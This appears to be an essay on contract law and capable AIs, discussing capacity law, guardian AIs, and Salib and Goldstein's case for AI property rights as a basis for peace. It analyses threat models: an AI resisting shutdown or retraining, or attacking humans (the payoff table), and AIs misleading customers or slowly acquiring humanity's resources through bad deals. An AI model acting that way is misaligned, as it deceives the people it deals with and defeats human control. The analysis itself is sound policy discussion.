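Many adults will object to needing an AI's permission to spend their own money, and English law gives them some support. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat people as unable to decide just because they make an unwise decision, or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. The woman is an ordinary adult who may have run a business and raised children. Calling her incapable because a machine is cleverer would also give governments and companies an excuse to decide many other things for her.

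English law also lets an adult use a lasting power of attorney to choose, while she still has capacity, who will decide for her if she loses it. This suits guardian AIs better than a court appointment, because she could pick her own guardian, decide which kinds of deals it covers and dismiss it. A seller's AI would try to persuade her to dismiss the guardian, so a dismissal should take effect only after some weeks. Limits on persuasion and on the deals themselves would need to protect people who choose no guardian.

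For most purchases, support should be enough. An AI can explain a phone contract and let the customer decide, since a mistake will cost her little. Rules that require a deal to be refused are easier to defend when the commitment is large and irreversible and no independent human can explain its terms. Few deals are like that now, and most sellers of pensions and loans could keep such deals rare by offering simpler products.

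### A reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. This is nearly the opposite of forbidding deals with powerful AIs, which would be the obvious way to avoid deals that people cannot understand. The paper considers AIs that would act for themselves and not for a company or a user, would be at least as capable as people, and would have goals that partly conflict with ours.

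Today an AI is the property of its owner, who can switch it off or retrain it if its goals are inconvenient. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to strike before it could. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
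| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. A peace contract wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

Ordinary contracts can help because each is small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing power. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001 from peace, more than it could have gained by attacking. Both sides then do best by continuing to trade, provided each expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

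They also explain why an AI might want to trade with people who are worse than it is at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and use its chips for something more valuable. The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live, such as energy. In *44*, an interview with the podcast host Filan (2025), Salib also accepted that the argument does not apply to an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from humans.

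### What if the deals are bad?

Salib and Goldstein use "exploitation" to mean humans exploiting AIs. They consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, so owners could still make them work. In one version of their model this prevents conflict, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for the humans. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone.

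The argument is also weaker if AIs exploit people. Salib told Filan that people make a contract only if they get more out of it than they put in, but this assumes they can judge the deal. Suppose an AI bargains so well that it keeps 4.5 of the 6 units that each deal creates. People then need 3,334 deals, twice as many as with an even split, before peace is worth more to them than an attack. If the AI misleads them into losing 1 unit on each deal, no number of deals makes peace worthwhile for them.

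The peace might still hold, because people who don't notice their losses have no reason to fight. An AI that wanted humanity's resources could then acquire them one contract at a time, and trade would have prevented a war without protecting the people who traded. Filan suggests that reputation could keep AIs honest even without courts, but this depends on customers knowing when somebody has cheated them.

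Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights. The law could punish it for fraud and bar it from some kinds of deals, much as a dishonest lawyer loses his licence. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so fines would work on it as they do on companies. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a general right to privacy, which could help inspectors examine how AIs treat customers. But fraud law does not cover a deal that is honest but terrible for the customer. Linarelli asks, but does not answer, whether designers should handicap an AI so that it cannot out-negotiate people. A handicap would be hard to verify and could remove the abilities that make the AI worth dealing with.

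### Undoing deals without ending trade

If humans could undo every contract with an AI, as minors can, they might keep a vaccine the AI supplied and take back the computing power they had given in exchange. An AI that expected this would not trade, and would lose the reason for peace that trade provides. Companies that deal with people through AI systems would avoid anyone who might back out, as a car dealer avoids selling to minors. Ordinary people would then lose access to valuable goods, as children lose access to credit.

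The rule on necessaries is a better model. It keeps the sale but replaces the agreed price with a reasonable one, so the seller gets paid but gains nothing from exploitation. A court could likewise let the vaccine deal stand and reduce what people owe for it. Judges could estimate a reasonable price from what competing AIs would charge, if competitors exist and aren't colluding. When a deal can't stand, the Tennessee approach would let people cancel but make them pay for what they had used. Linarelli mentions that the law might require an AI to carry insurance or place assets in escrow with a neutral third party. Either could be used to pay people back.

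Unlike these remedies, a tax can protect people without anyone having to recognise an unfair deal. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib propose taxing large fortunes, whoever holds them, and redistributing the money, in response to the worry that AIs will grow rich at people's expense. If every person received a share, somebody who had signed a hundred bad contracts would still have an income. The law would have to stop people from signing away future payments, since an AI could otherwise persuade them to sell those too. It would also have to limit what AIs may spend on political influence, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, because AIs could otherwise persuade voters to abolish the tax.
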